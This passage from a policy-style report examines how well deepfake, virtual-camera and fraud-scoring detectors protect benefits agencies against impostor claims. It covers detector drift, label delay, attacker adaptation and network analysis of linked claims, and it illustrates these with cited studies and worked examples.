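Paid products vary just as much. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors, including five commercial services, on 100 deliberately difficult images. The two best services caught 99 and 84 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14 and 10 percent of the genuine photos. At their default settings, the other three flagged no genuine photos but caught only 25 to 35 percent of the fakes. Two of those three had an AUC of 0.90 or higher, so a lower threshold would have caught many more fakes.

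These false positive rates are very rough because the test used only 21 genuine photos. The fakes also included video stills and edited scenes that nobody would submit to a benefits agency. The test is better evidence that two products with similar AUCs can behave very differently than of how often either would fail in an identity check.

### Asking the applicant to move

Firc and colleagues tested a system closer to what an applicant faces. Six volunteers recorded 108 live video sessions, 36 of them genuine. In the other 72, a volunteer impersonated someone else, using one of two live face-swapping programs that fed a virtual camera. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions, usually six, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face.

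A detector that had never been trained on either face-swapping program had an AUC of 0.878 when the person held still. When the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions, the AUC rose to 0.988. The movements helped because they caused visible errors in the face swaps, which the detector could pick up. Proving that a person was present would not have helped, since the attackers were real people who could follow instructions.

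Turning the head gave some of the best detection results, but smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering the face made detection worse against one of the programs, lowering the AUC to 0.840 from 0.910 for holding still. That program already had a way of handling objects in front of the face, although the researchers did not test whether this was the cause. A challenge that exposed older software may therefore reveal less in newer software, which is one reason detectors become less effective over time.

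The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. These are the most encouraging results for defenders in any of the trials here, but the volunteers were all from one broad ethnic group, and the numbers are so small that the false positive rate of 11 percent could easily be a few percent or much higher in a larger trial. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, so the figures may understate how often the system stops attackers, how often it fails honest people, or both.

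The attackers also took longer to satisfy each request, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the program, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. Part of this difference is delay added by the software, so it could shrink on faster computers. An agency that relied on it would also penalize people who are slow because of age, disability or a bad connection.

### Checking the camera and the phone

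Even when an image looks genuine, a system can check whether it came from a physical camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this without analyzing the image. The software asks the camera to change its settings and records the response, because physical cameras and programs that imitate them tend to respond differently. The researchers trained and tested models on about 32,800 browser sessions, including 2,812 that they had labeled as attacks.

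| Attacks that get through | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The models had AUCs above 0.9, yet even the mildest setting would flag mostly genuine users at an agency where attacks are rare. Suppose 1 session in 100 is an attack. Out of 10,000 sessions, the software would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 1,445 of the 9,900 genuine users, so only about 6 percent of the flagged people would be attackers. The researchers, who work for the verification company Verigram, propose using the software as one layer among several and say that training on more data improved the results noticeably. Their method covers only virtual cameras, so a criminal who replaces the video at some other point in the system would avoid it.

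Rantahalvari and colleagues, some of whom work for the verification company Candour, studied a different signal: the slight movement that a phone's sensors record when its owner holds it to take a selfie. They compared 375 genuine recordings from 30 people with 35 simulated attacks. Their two leading models rejected at most 2.4 percent of genuine recordings but let 32 and 44 percent of the simulated attacks through. The models caught every phone that was lying on a table or fixed to a mount. They would not help against an attacker who holds a real phone while software replaces its video, because the movement would be genuine.

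This is a weak detector, but it burdens honest people very little, so it could be worth adding to a stronger one. A strict virtual-camera check, however, would send most genuine users elsewhere for verification. A benefits agency would have to pay for staff or post office counters to handle these cases.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning has caused large losses elsewhere. Vinogradov recounts a 2019 case in which fraudsters used AI software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $243,000. That fraud relied on the victim knowing the voice. A call center worker at a benefits agency has never heard the claimant, so the caller needs only a voice of plausible age and sex and the right personal details. Cloning a particular person's voice matters mainly if the agency uses voice recognition to identify callers or if a worker compares the call with an earlier one. Otherwise,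 AI would help fraudsters by making calls in large numbers.

### From a laboratory error rate to a payment

A fake that gets past one detector costs the agency money only if the applicant also passes the other identity checks and qualifies for the benefit. Suppose a document check accepts 30 percent of forged licenses and a face check accepts 10 percent of swapped faces. If the two fail independently, 3 percent of applicants who use both fakes will pass. But a thief who puts his own photo on the license can pass the face check with his real face, so his chance of passing both is 30 percent. The checks may also fail together, for instance if a blurred video hides flaws in both the card and the face.

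A 3 percent success rate can still be profitable. If the license and the stolen identity cost $20 and every other check passes, a $10,000 claim has an expected profit of $280, while a $300 grant has an expected loss of $11. The laboratory results are therefore more worrying for programs that pay large sums, unless an agency also catches the thief by comparing his claims. Labor and the cost of moving the money would reduce the return in both cases.

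Most of these experiments count every fake the researchers make, including the bad ones, while a criminal can throw away his worst attempts and repeat whatever worked. If he has a 3 percent chance each time and the system allows five independent attempts, his chance of passing at least once is about 14 percent. But repeated failures under one name or from one device give the agency a reason to stop him, and a laboratory detector that judges one image at a time can't use that information.

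An agency is likely to reject honest people more often than researchers do in laboratory trials. Laboratory volunteers have a good camera, decent light and someone to explain what to do, while people applying for unemployment benefits may have a cracked phone, an old license or a weak connection. These false rejections limit how strictly the agency can set its threshold. Laboratory trials are more useful for comparing detectors, or for learning which kinds of forgery are hardest to catch, than for predicting what share of false claims an agency will pay.

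### Accounts that passed Login.gov

The best field evidence comes from Login.gov, which has more than 100 million user accounts and serves 54 agencies and states, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, finished a trial of remote proofing at IAL2 in March 2025. Cruz Cain reported that an outside reviewer helped confirm that the service worked as intended. GSA opened it to all users. That kind of review can show that a service follows the federal guidelines, but not necessarily how well it performs against people trying to defeat it.

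In April, an organization that GSA did not name flagged numerous accounts that had passed the IAL2 process. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated all of them and found indicators of fraud. GSA described the episode in a partly redacted May 2025 contract notice, reported by Biometric Update, and said the platform would be at greater risk without another layer of verification. The notice was meant to justify buying from a limited set of suppliers, so GSA had a reason to stress the danger. But it also had a reason not to admit that its own service had failed, which makes the basic fact more credible.

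The notice shows that impostors, or people who looked very much like impostors, passed a federal identity check at the level that states now use for unemployment claims. Their success rate can't be calculated from the notice because GSA published neither the number of fraudulent accounts nor the number of attempts. A fraudulent account also doesn't necessarily lead to a payment.

Cruz Cain does not mention AI as the method in her testimony. The thieves could have used forged licenses with their own photos, pictures of stolen licenses, or willing accomplices like the ones Hall described. It is also unclear whether they had to pass a face comparison. Cruz Cain calls Login.gov's process "non-biometric" and lists its checks as covering the license image, the personal data, the motor vehicle record and the phone number, but she also gives selfies as an example of evidence at IAL2. If the process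 did not compare faces, the accounts are not evidence about deepfakes.

Of the listed checks, only the image review and the phone check could stop a forged license that has the victim's true details and another person's photo. Cruz Cain describes the motor vehicle service as receiving the license's data, and she does not mention a comparison with the state's photo on file. The image review is therefore the main defense against a substituted photo, the alteration that the detectors in *FantasyID* were worst at catching.

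GSA has since bought more identity checks. In July 2026 it awarded a $163 million identity proofing contract to Xcelerate Solutions, with Socure as a subcontractor. Biometric Update reported that LexisNexis Risk Solutions won $218 million in awards the next month under a program that covers document authentication, biometric verification and fraud detection. LexisNexis was already checking license images for Login.gov.

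## Why fraud detectors lose accuracy over time

A laboratory trial measures how well a detector works at one moment. An agency may keep the same detector for years while its claimants change and criminals try new methods. If detectors lose accuracy faster than agencies update them, the balance shifts toward attackers between updates, however good the detector was when the agency bought it.

### What changes when a detector drifts

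Let X stand for what a detector receives about a claim, such as the bank, the address and the work history, and let y stand for whether the claim is fraudulent. P(X, y) is how often each combination of the two occurs. According to the formal definition in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), concept drift occurs when P(X, y) differs between two dates by more than a chosen amount δ:

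‖P₂(X, y) − P₁(X, y)‖ > δ

A fraud detector can lose accuracy when the mix of incoming claims, P(X), changes, or when the chance that a claim with given details is fraudulent, P(y|X), changes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls the first change covariate shift and the second real concept drift. Real concept drift matters more because the same details now call for a different decision, and it is what people usually mean by "concept drift".

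Fraud detectors can lose accuracy over time for three reasons, as a made-up example shows. A state receives 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them false, and its only detector is a rule that flags claims paid to online-only banks.

| | Claims flagged | Of which false | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 400 | 80% | 40% |
| 2,000 more honest claimants use online banks | 3,000 | 400 | 80% | 13% |
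| A new gang files 500 extra false claims through ordinary banks | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Criminals learn the rule and move 350 claims to ordinary banks | 650 | 50 | 10% | 8% |

When honest claimants change, the rule catches as much fraud as before but flags 2,600 honest people instead of 600. When the new gang arrives, recall halves even though nobody was trying to evade the rule. When criminals respond to the rule, it becomes almost useless and produces fewer flags, so an official who counted flags might conclude that fraud had fallen.

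At least one state has experienced this kind of drift. It checked identities with questions that only the right person should have been able to answer, but data breaches gave thieves the answers, making a correct answer nearly worthless as evidence of honesty. *Validate Identity*, which the nonprofit U.S. Digital Response based on its own interviews, quotes an official who found that the check was stopping only real claimants who got the answers wrong: "We were stopping the wrong people."

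Simple rules, like trained models, become less effective over time. According to *ARMS* (2020), which describes software for managing fraud rules, rules usually perform well when a company introduces them, but some later become redundant or make the whole system worse as fraudsters change their strategies.

### How quickly real models decay

Lending data show how far honest applicants can change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tracked, through 2018, a model trained on 2008 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The model's population stability index, which compares the spread of its scores at two dates, rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018 because of real changes in borrowers and lending standards. Financial companies commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. The test is extreme because a lender would normally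 update its model several times in ten years.

Change can also be sudden. *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers* (Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues, 2025) compared loan applicants before and after economic shocks, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the maximum. The shift was 0.23 in Tajikistan after a trade conflict and 0.18 in Azerbaijan after an armed conflict, compared with 0.005 in Uzbekistan, where there was no obvious shock. The data concern failure to repay loans, not fraud, but a recession could cause a similar shift among people claiming unemployment benefits. Many would be claiming for the first time, and a model trained in better times might flag them as unusual.

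A large shift in the data doesn't always make a detector less accurate. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained fraud models on the earliest 60 percent of a public set of real card transactions and tested them on four later periods. Between 54 and 70 percent of the features had shifted significantly in each later period, but a supervised model, which learns from past cases marked as fraudulent or honest, showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

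An unsupervised model, which only looks for transactions unlike the rest, did worse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining raised the score by 6 to 10 percent but did not stop the decline. Some of the fall may not be decay, because fraud was rarer in the later periods, which lowers precision even if a detector works as well as before.

This is the most encouraging evidence for defenders on how long a fraud model stays accurate, but the data cover only 182 days and predate ChatGPT. *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (2022) also found signs of decay in the same data. Two automated model-building systems, using the ordinary method of estimating AUC, overstated their results on later transactions by 11.4 and 6.3 percent. This is probably because the ordinary method mixes transactions from different dates, so a model can learn from cases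 that happened after the ones it has to judge. An agency buying a detector should therefore ask how it performed on claims filed after its training ended.

Malware detectors can lose accuracy much faster. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), models trained in July and early August caught only 60 to 75 percent of malicious programs in some weeks of October, while models trained in September caught more than 95 percent. Malware writers have a strong reason to change their programs once antivirus software recognizes them. Benefits fraud probably lies between the two cases, because criminals can change the wording of a claim as easily as malware writers can change code, but some of the claim's other details are harder to change.

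### When attackers respond to the detector

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study this third cause of drift as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. The Contestant sees the rule and can change his details from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). He chooses x′ to maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

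The Contestant gains 2 by going from rejected to accepted, so he changes his details only if some acceptable version costs him less than 2. The Jury wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original details, and it has to choose the classifier f knowing how the Contestant will respond. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

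An agency's best response to faked claims is often to set a stricter threshold than it would otherwise need. Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000, a detector scores how well a claim is supported, and genuine claims score at least 60. If each extra point costs $100 to fake, a fraudster will pay for almost 10 points. The agency can set the threshold at 70, so that faking enough points to pass isn't worth the cost for anyone whose true score is below 60. But an honest claimant with a score of 62 then has to gain 8 more points or lose the benefit.

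If generative AI cuts the cost of a point to $10, the criminal can afford almost 100 points, and no threshold on this score will separate him from honest people. The agency then needs a score based on things that are still expensive to fake.

Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on 7,076 user tips from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers would find it easy to change some features, such as a tip's length, and hard to change others, such as the number of followers. They then simulated spammers who changed their tips to avoid detection. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the spammers made only small changes, and even when the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. Real spammers might have behaved differently, but the lesson should also apply to benefits fraud. A feature that predicts fraud slightly less well may be a better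 choice if criminals can't easily change it.

When costs follow no convenient pattern, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule, unless P and PLS, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. This matters less in practice, because an agency can improve a rule without finding the best one.

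In the game, the Contestant also knows the rule, whereas agencies keep theirs secret. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a reliable defense, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Benefits agencies are exposed to both risks, because they have to give people they reject a decision that can be appealed, and criminals exchange advice about state systems on forums.

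#### Auditing features that are easy to fake

An agency can also keep using an easily faked feature and audit what applicants claim about it. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or lie about his assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a penalty of 2 if he is caught. If the institution catches 5 percent of lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so he lies. If it catches 40 percent, the expected cost is 1.0, so he earns the credential. Audits also produce false accusations, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best with the least auditing that deters cheating.

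Audits deter real claimants who lie much more effectively than they deter impostors. A real claimant can lose money or face prosecution if an audit exposes him, while a criminal abroad who files under a stolen name loses only the payout and the cost of the claim. Because filing costs so little compared with the payout, audits would have to catch nearly every false claim to deter him. Audits of impostors can still save money by stopping payments.

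### Fraud that moves to another state

Criminals can get around a detector by targeting an agency that doesn't have one. USDR's state interviews are the best field evidence that they do this with unemployment insurance. As states tightened their checks, criminals moved to other states. They also moved from Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to ordinary unemployment insurance, or broke into existing accounts and changed the bank details instead of filing new claims. The pandemic-era forums that ProPublica reviewed suggest how word of these changes could have spread.

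The interviews are undated, and USDR gives no count of the claims that moved. Criminals may also have gone elsewhere for other reasons, such as higher benefits or faster approvals in another state. Measuring the movement would require fraud rates from several states before and after one of them introduced a new check. Those rates would have to come from random samples, not from the number of cases each state found.

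If fraud moves in this way, a state's own figures will overstate how much its new check reduced fraud nationally. If the check stops 1,000 false claims in one state and criminals then successfully file 600 of them in other states, it has reduced fraud by only 400 claims. In the states that receive the 600, fraud rises for no reason visible in their own records. One state official told USDR that a national rule requiring every state to take part in data sharing would be better. Such a rule would leave criminals fewer states to target, although they could still turn to a different program.

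### Verdicts that arrive late or never

To notice drift, an agency has to compare a detector's predictions with the truth, which it learns slowly. Label delay is the time between a claim and the discovery that it was fraudulent. Even credit card companies, whose customers can see every transaction, face some delay. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a real detection system blocked only 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and most within a week to ten days. Thieves move faster than that. On about two-thirds of the accounts, the next four transactions after the first fraud came within the same day.

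A benefits agency may wait far longer than a card company to learn that a payment was fraudulent, because victims of identity theft don't get a monthly statement of the benefits paid in their name. USDR found that some thefts come to light when the real person files a claim and the state has to undo the false one, which could be years later or never. Card companies also limit the delay by setting deadlines for disputing a charge, but a victim of benefits fraud might report it at any time.

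The second problem is selective labels. As *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains, an alert leads to an investigation, which produces a verdict. Claims that the detector passes get no verdict unless somebody complains. The agency may also never learn that the detector wrongly rejected a claim if the honest person who filed it gives up.

Suppose criminals file 1,000 false claims. The detector flags 600, reviewers confirm them all, and one in eight of the other 400, or 50, comes to light in some other way. The agency knows of 650 frauds and its detector caught 600 of them, so recall appears to be 92 percent when it is really 60. Suppose criminals then adapt and the detector flags only 300. If one in eight of the other 700 comes to light, recall appears to be 77 percent when it is really 30. The agency can see that its detector has got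 worse, but it can't tell how much fraud the detector is missing.

Retraining can make this worse, because a model trained only on confirmed cases learns mostly about the kinds of fraud the agency already catches. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* partly deals with the delay by combining two models, one trained on older transactions whose status is reasonably settled and the other on recent alerts that investigators have judged. The second model responds faster to new fraud, but only if the fraud triggers an alert.

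*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes mathematically between outdated and biased estimates of a detector's accuracy. If the delay in receiving verdicts is unrelated to the detector's decisions and to whether a claim is fraudulent, an agency's estimate is out of date but otherwise sound. If the delay is related to either, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Parreira and Prati, who tested seven lengths of delay on eleven data sets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew.

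Random audits remove much of the bias. The agency investigates a random sample of the claims that the detector passed. Suppose 50,000 claims passed and 400 of them were false. An audit of 1,000 would find about 8, but by chance it could easily find 3 or 14, so the agency's estimate could range from 150 to 700 frauds. Even an estimate this rough would reveal a large fall in recall that the agency can't see in its own caseload. The auditors also have to contact the person named on the claim, because a stolen identity with correct details will look valid in the records. Each audit takes time from reviewers who already have too many flagged claims to examine.

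### Watching for drift without verdicts

Many companies try to avoid waiting for confirmed fraud labels by monitoring the detector's inputs and scores, and they investigate if the mix of transactions changes. This can't detect a change in the probability that a given transaction is fraudulent, P(y|X), when the mix of transactions, P(X), stays the same, because the overall pattern of inputs and scores doesn't change.

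In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026), Solozobov tested how much this matters. He used the same card data as Ozechi, about 590,000 transactions, and trained a simple model on the first 30 days. He then divided the remaining data into five periods and created three kinds of drift.

| Simulated drift | Periods in which monitoring detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three input features | 5 of 5 |
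| Noise in the features and changed fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Changed fraud labels only, with features untouched | 0 of 5 |

One simulation relabeled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2 percent. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as they did with no simulated drift.

The experiment's design guaranteed the zero, because the monitors use only the features and the scores, and Solozobov changed neither. The result shows a logical limit of the monitors but does not measure how often real fraud changes in ways they cannot detect. Real criminals who file honest-looking claims increase the number of such claims, which might change the mix enough for a monitor to detect. The perfect scores in the other two cases overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. Solozobov counted drift as detected when a monitoring score fell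 clearly below its value in the same period without drift, and an agency has no drift-free version of the present for comparison.

He also implemented only three of the seven kinds of monitoring he describes. Some of the other four, such as comparing the verdicts of several models or tracking complaints, might do better against fraud that looks honest. An agency could count how many people report that somebody has already claimed benefits in their name. That count depends on victims rather than on how the false claims look. Criminals can't easily suppress those reports, although they arrive late.

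### Detectors that keep updating

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system of the same name that Amazon uses to weight several risk scores for each order. Whenever the true status of an order becomes known, the system automatically adjusts the weights, so a score that has stopped predicting fraud gradually counts for less. It can also be set to discount older orders faster.

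Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters "poke" around a system looking for holes and then concentrate just below the threshold at which the company investigates. FraudFox therefore gives the most weight to orders near that threshold. An order's weight is βe^(−αD), where D is its distance from the threshold and the company tunes α and β. The weight is β at the threshold and falls exponentially as D grows.

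To test FraudFox, Butler and colleagues simulated two risk scores, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, and swapped them partway through. Errors jumped immediately. They stayed high for a model with fixed weights, but FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it forgot old data. A graph shows lower fraud losses after Amazon introduced the system, but the researchers, who work for Amazon, give no figures.

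A benefits agency would find this harder. FraudFox learns from orders that the company has already confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate, and an agency may know little about which of last month's claims were fraudulent. Reweighting also helps only if at least one of the scores still works. If generative AI made every score based on documents and text unreliable at once, the system would have no better score to switch to.

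Detectors of fake images also need updates. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, open-source detectors had an AUC 45 to 50 percent lower than on academic tests. Age was only part of the problem, because three open-source models were still only 61 to 69 percent accurate after researchers retrained them on part of the collection. The best commercial detector reached 82 percent. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised the accuracy of one of these approaches from 63 to 81 percent, mainly by choosing better training settings, so poor training can make a detector look obsolete.

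BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, tested whether frequent updates help. It runs a competition in which some participants earn money by making fakes that fool current detectors and others by building better detectors. It bases its product on the winners. In July 2026, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys) compared three versions of the company's image detector and three of its video detector on fakes from recent generators.

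| Version | Image AUC | Video AUC |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Only the November versions had not been trained on fakes from these generators. The later versions had trained on other fakes from the same families, so their higher scores reflect the benefit of updating rather than an ability to recognize unfamiliar fakes. The company may also have changed the models' design between versions. Still, the table suggests that an agency would lose roughly 6 points of AUC by keeping a five-month-old image detector.

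Miyachi and Uys also tested the April versions on fakes made more than two months later. The image detector caught 93, 92 and 92 percent in three successive weeks, and the video detector caught 79, 81 and 81 percent. So neither detector collapsed within a few months. But three weeks is too short to measure a trend, and the test included no real images, so it couldn't measure the false positive rate.

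The false positive rate is the main weakness. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April detector caught only 24 percent of fakes when BitMind set it to flag 1 percent of real ones. That figure is imprecise because 1 percent of the test's 429 real videos is only about four. If it held for an agency where 1 in 100 applicants submits a fake video, the detector would catch 24 of the 100 fakes among 10,000 applicants and flag 99 honest people. Updating a detector keeps it from getting worse against new fakes but doesn't make it accurate enough to reject applicants by itself.

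### What delay does to retraining

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector's recall is 90 percent when an agency trains it and falls by 5 percentage points a month. If the agency retrains it once a year, recall falls to 30 percent before each retraining and averages 60 percent. If the agency retrains it every quarter, recall falls to 75 percent and averages 82.5 percent.

This assumes that the agency knows which of yesterday's claims were fraudulent. If the agency takes four months to find out, a newly trained model is already four months out of date. Its recall starts at 70 percent, falls to 55 percent by the end of the quarter, and averages 62.5 percent.

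| Retraining | No label delay | Four-month label delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 60% | 40% |
| Quarterly | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Monthly | 87.5% | 67.5% |

If L is the delay in getting verdicts and T is the time between retrainings, both in months, average recall is 90 − 5(L + T/2) percent. Cutting the delay by one month therefore raises average recall as much as shortening the time between retrainings by two months. The agency that retrains quarterly with a four-month delay averages 62.5 percent, barely better than the 60 percent of one that retrains yearly with no delay. Getting verdicts within a month would raise its average to 77.5 percent, while retraining every month with the old delay would raise it to only 67.5 percent.

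Real decay is unlikely to be so regular. The malware models lost roughly 10 points a month, twice the rate in the example, while the supervised card fraud model had no measurable loss. Recall also wouldn't keep falling at a constant rate, because some criminals never change their methods. Retraining might not restore recall to 90 percent if the new fraud is harder to tell from honest claims. In that case the agency needs new information about claimants, because retraining more often on the old information won't help much.

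Label delay should also be longest for the most skillful frauds. A clumsy false claim might be discovered within days, while a careful impostor with a victim's correct details could remain hidden for years. An agency that trains its detector only on recent verdicts will therefore be better prepared for clumsy criminals than for careful ones. Matching rules, such as a check for many claims paid to one bank account, have the advantage of not needing to be retrained on verdicts.

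### Does generative AI speed up the decay?

Criminals' use of AI probably makes fraud detectors lose accuracy faster. A criminal who once reused the same work history can now produce a new one for every claim, so a detector trained on last month's wording becomes outdated sooner. AI also makes it cheaper to file many slightly different claims and learn which ones the agency pays. New image generators appear often, and each may leave traces that detectors have not learned to find.

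But detectors were losing accuracy before criminals had AI tools. The state whose identity questions stopped working was facing criminals with stolen data, and the criminals who moved between states needed only to read a forum. AI also does little to change some of the features that detectors use, such as the bank account or the employer's wage reports. It may also help agencies decide cases sooner, for instance by summarizing files for reviewers, which would shorten the label delay.

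None of these studies measures the effect of generative AI on detectors of benefits fraud. The BitMind comparison comes closest to measuring decay against AI, but it covers images and videos from many sources and has no earlier period as a baseline. To find out, an agency could copy the design of the malware study. It would keep old versions of its model, run each on every later month of claims, and record how quickly recall fell. Random audits would have to determine which claims were fraudulent, because using only confirmed cases would make the old models look better than they were.

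The agency would then compare how fast the detector lost accuracy before and after generative AI became widely available. The pandemic makes this difficult, since both claimants and criminals changed greatly in 2020 and 2021. Comparing models that use different features would be more convincing. If AI is responsible, a model that relies on wording and document images should have begun to lose accuracy faster than one that relies on bank accounts and wage records, in the same state and the same months. If both lose accuracy equally fast, the cause is more likely something else, such as a data breach or a gang arriving from another state.

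## Finding fraud in patterns across many claims

A detector can also compare claims with each other. This may keep working even when every claim looks genuine, if people who file false claims in bulk leave traces that the claims share. During the pandemic, criminals often did, for example by using one email address for thousands of payments. It is less clear whether they will still leave such traces when generative AI lets them give every claim its own story.

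### Scale, connections and outliers

According to Thomas, federal and state officials look for three signs of organized fraud: scale, connections and outliers. Scale means many actions in a short time, such as thousands of benefit applications. Connections are links between people or records, such as several people sharing the same personal details. Outliers are values far outside the normal range, such as claims on Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, that make no sense for the place or time.

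Bursts of similar claims, shared details and outliers can all have innocent explanations. If a factory closes, the state may receive 2,000 claims in a day from one town, all naming the same employer. Couples share bank accounts, and residents of a shelter share an address. Someone who held three part-time jobs in two states may be an outlier without having committed fraud.

Generative AI probably weakens outlier detection the most, because criminals can use it to write typical work histories for false claims. They can hide the scale of a fraud by filing slowly, but that delays their money and gives the agency time to close the gap they are using. Connections between claims are the hardest to hide, because replacing some of the things that claims share takes money or another person's help.

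### A small graph of claims

Analysts look for connections by drawing a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point can be a claim, with a line joining any two claims that share a bank account, device or address. Suppose a state receives these eight claims, and a gang filed the first four.

| Claim | Bank account | Device | Address | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | P | 12 Oak St | False |
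| 2 | A | Q | 4 Hill Rd | False |
| 3 | B | Q | 9 Lake Ave | False |
| 4 | B | R | 30 Mill St | False |
| 5 | C | S | 30 Mill St | Honest |
| 6 | D | T | 7 Park Ln | Honest |
| 7 | E | U | 7 Park Ln | Honest |
| 8 | F | V | 18 Bay St | Honest |

Claims 1 and 4 share no details, but they are linked through claims 2 and 3. Claims 1 and 2 share account A, claims 2 and 3 share device Q, and claims 3 and 4 share account B. If a victim reports any one of the four, the agency can find the other three, even if all four have perfect documents.

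The chain also reaches claim 5, whose honest owner lives in the building that the gang used as an address. Claims 6 and 7 come from a married couple. A rule that flagged every claim with a shared detail would flag all four false claims and these three honest ones, for a precision of 57 percent. If it ignored addresses, it would flag only the four false claims. Real systems therefore have to give some links more weight than others. Shared devices can also mislead, because hundreds of honest people may file from the same library computer.

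PRAC, the inspectors general's committee on pandemic spending, does this on a much larger scale. In its graph, each phone number, tax ID, street address, and internet address is a separate point. According to *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (Dieffenbach, 2026), the executive director's statement to the Senate, the graph has 622 million points and 1.65 billion relationships between them.

PRAC also traced a scheme in which 100 people applied 450 times in 24 states, an average of about 19 applications per state, and received $2.6 million in pandemic loans, Federal News Network reported. In a student aid case, one person submitted fraudulent applications involving more than 1,200 people and 100 schools, according to *GAO Finds State and Federal Agencies Need to Do More*, the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste's summary of a GAO report. That is around a dozen people per school,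 few enough that a college that sees only its own applicants could miss them.

Comparing records from two programs can also expose real people who lie. PRAC matched people who received low-income housing benefits with people who received Paycheck Protection Program loans. In over 40,000 cases, involving loans worth more than $860 million, the applicant had reported a much higher income for the loan than for housing. Dieffenbach notes that identity theft could explain some of these cases, so some of the people in the housing records may be victims.

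These cases support the defenders' premise, but they are a biased sample. Investigators find rings through connections between claims, so a ring whose claims had no connections would be missing from the record.

### What criminals can vary and what stays scarce

Criminals can change a claim's wording, work history and email address for almost nothing. Creating new email addresses takes only a supply of domains, which one ring that Socure described bought in bulk. Criminals can also rent internet addresses and use AI to produce a new face for each claim. As a result, none of these details reliably links claims any more.

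A fraudster needs an account to receive the money. Suppose each account he controls costs $200 (an invented price), each successful claim pays $10,000, and 2 percent of claims succeed. If he files 100 claims, he can expect to collect $20,000. If the state doesn't limit the number of claims per account, he can have all of it sent to one account. If the state allows only one claim per account, he needs 100 accounts, which cost $20,000, as much as he expects to collect. Most of that is spent on accounts for the 98 claims he expects to fail.

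The limit works here because other checks already stop most of his claims. If one in six of his claims succeeded, the rate one thief described during the pandemic, 100 claims would bring in about $167,000 and he could easily afford the accounts. A strict limit would also block couples who share an account, so an agency would do better to use it to trigger a review.

Bank accounts are scarce, but criminals can get more of them, as the student aid network did by recruiting dozens of Americans to open them. Organized groups also use prepaid debit cards and digital assets, according to Datos Insights' *Organized fraud groups a growing threat to financial institutions and AML programs*, a consultancy's summary of GAO's work. Generative AI could also help criminals open accounts, because a forged license and a swapped face that fool a benefits agency may also fool a bank that opens accounts online.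 The protection agencies get from spotting shared accounts therefore depends partly on how well banks check their customers.

Checking who owns the account that receives a payment makes it harder for a thief to use an accomplice's account. The Treasury Department's system for doing this became fully operational on September 30, 2026, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). If the check works, a thief who claims benefits as Murat Mayor needs an account in Murat Mayor's name. But Treasury screens the payments that it makes, and states pay unemployment benefits, so each state has to arrange its own check.

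### What data matching has saved

Treasury runs Do Not Pay, the main federal data-matching service. An agency submits its payees, and Treasury tells it which ones appear in records of deaths, barred contractors or unpaid federal debts. The service doesn't stop the payment. A match is a reason to look further, and the person may still be entitled to the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026).

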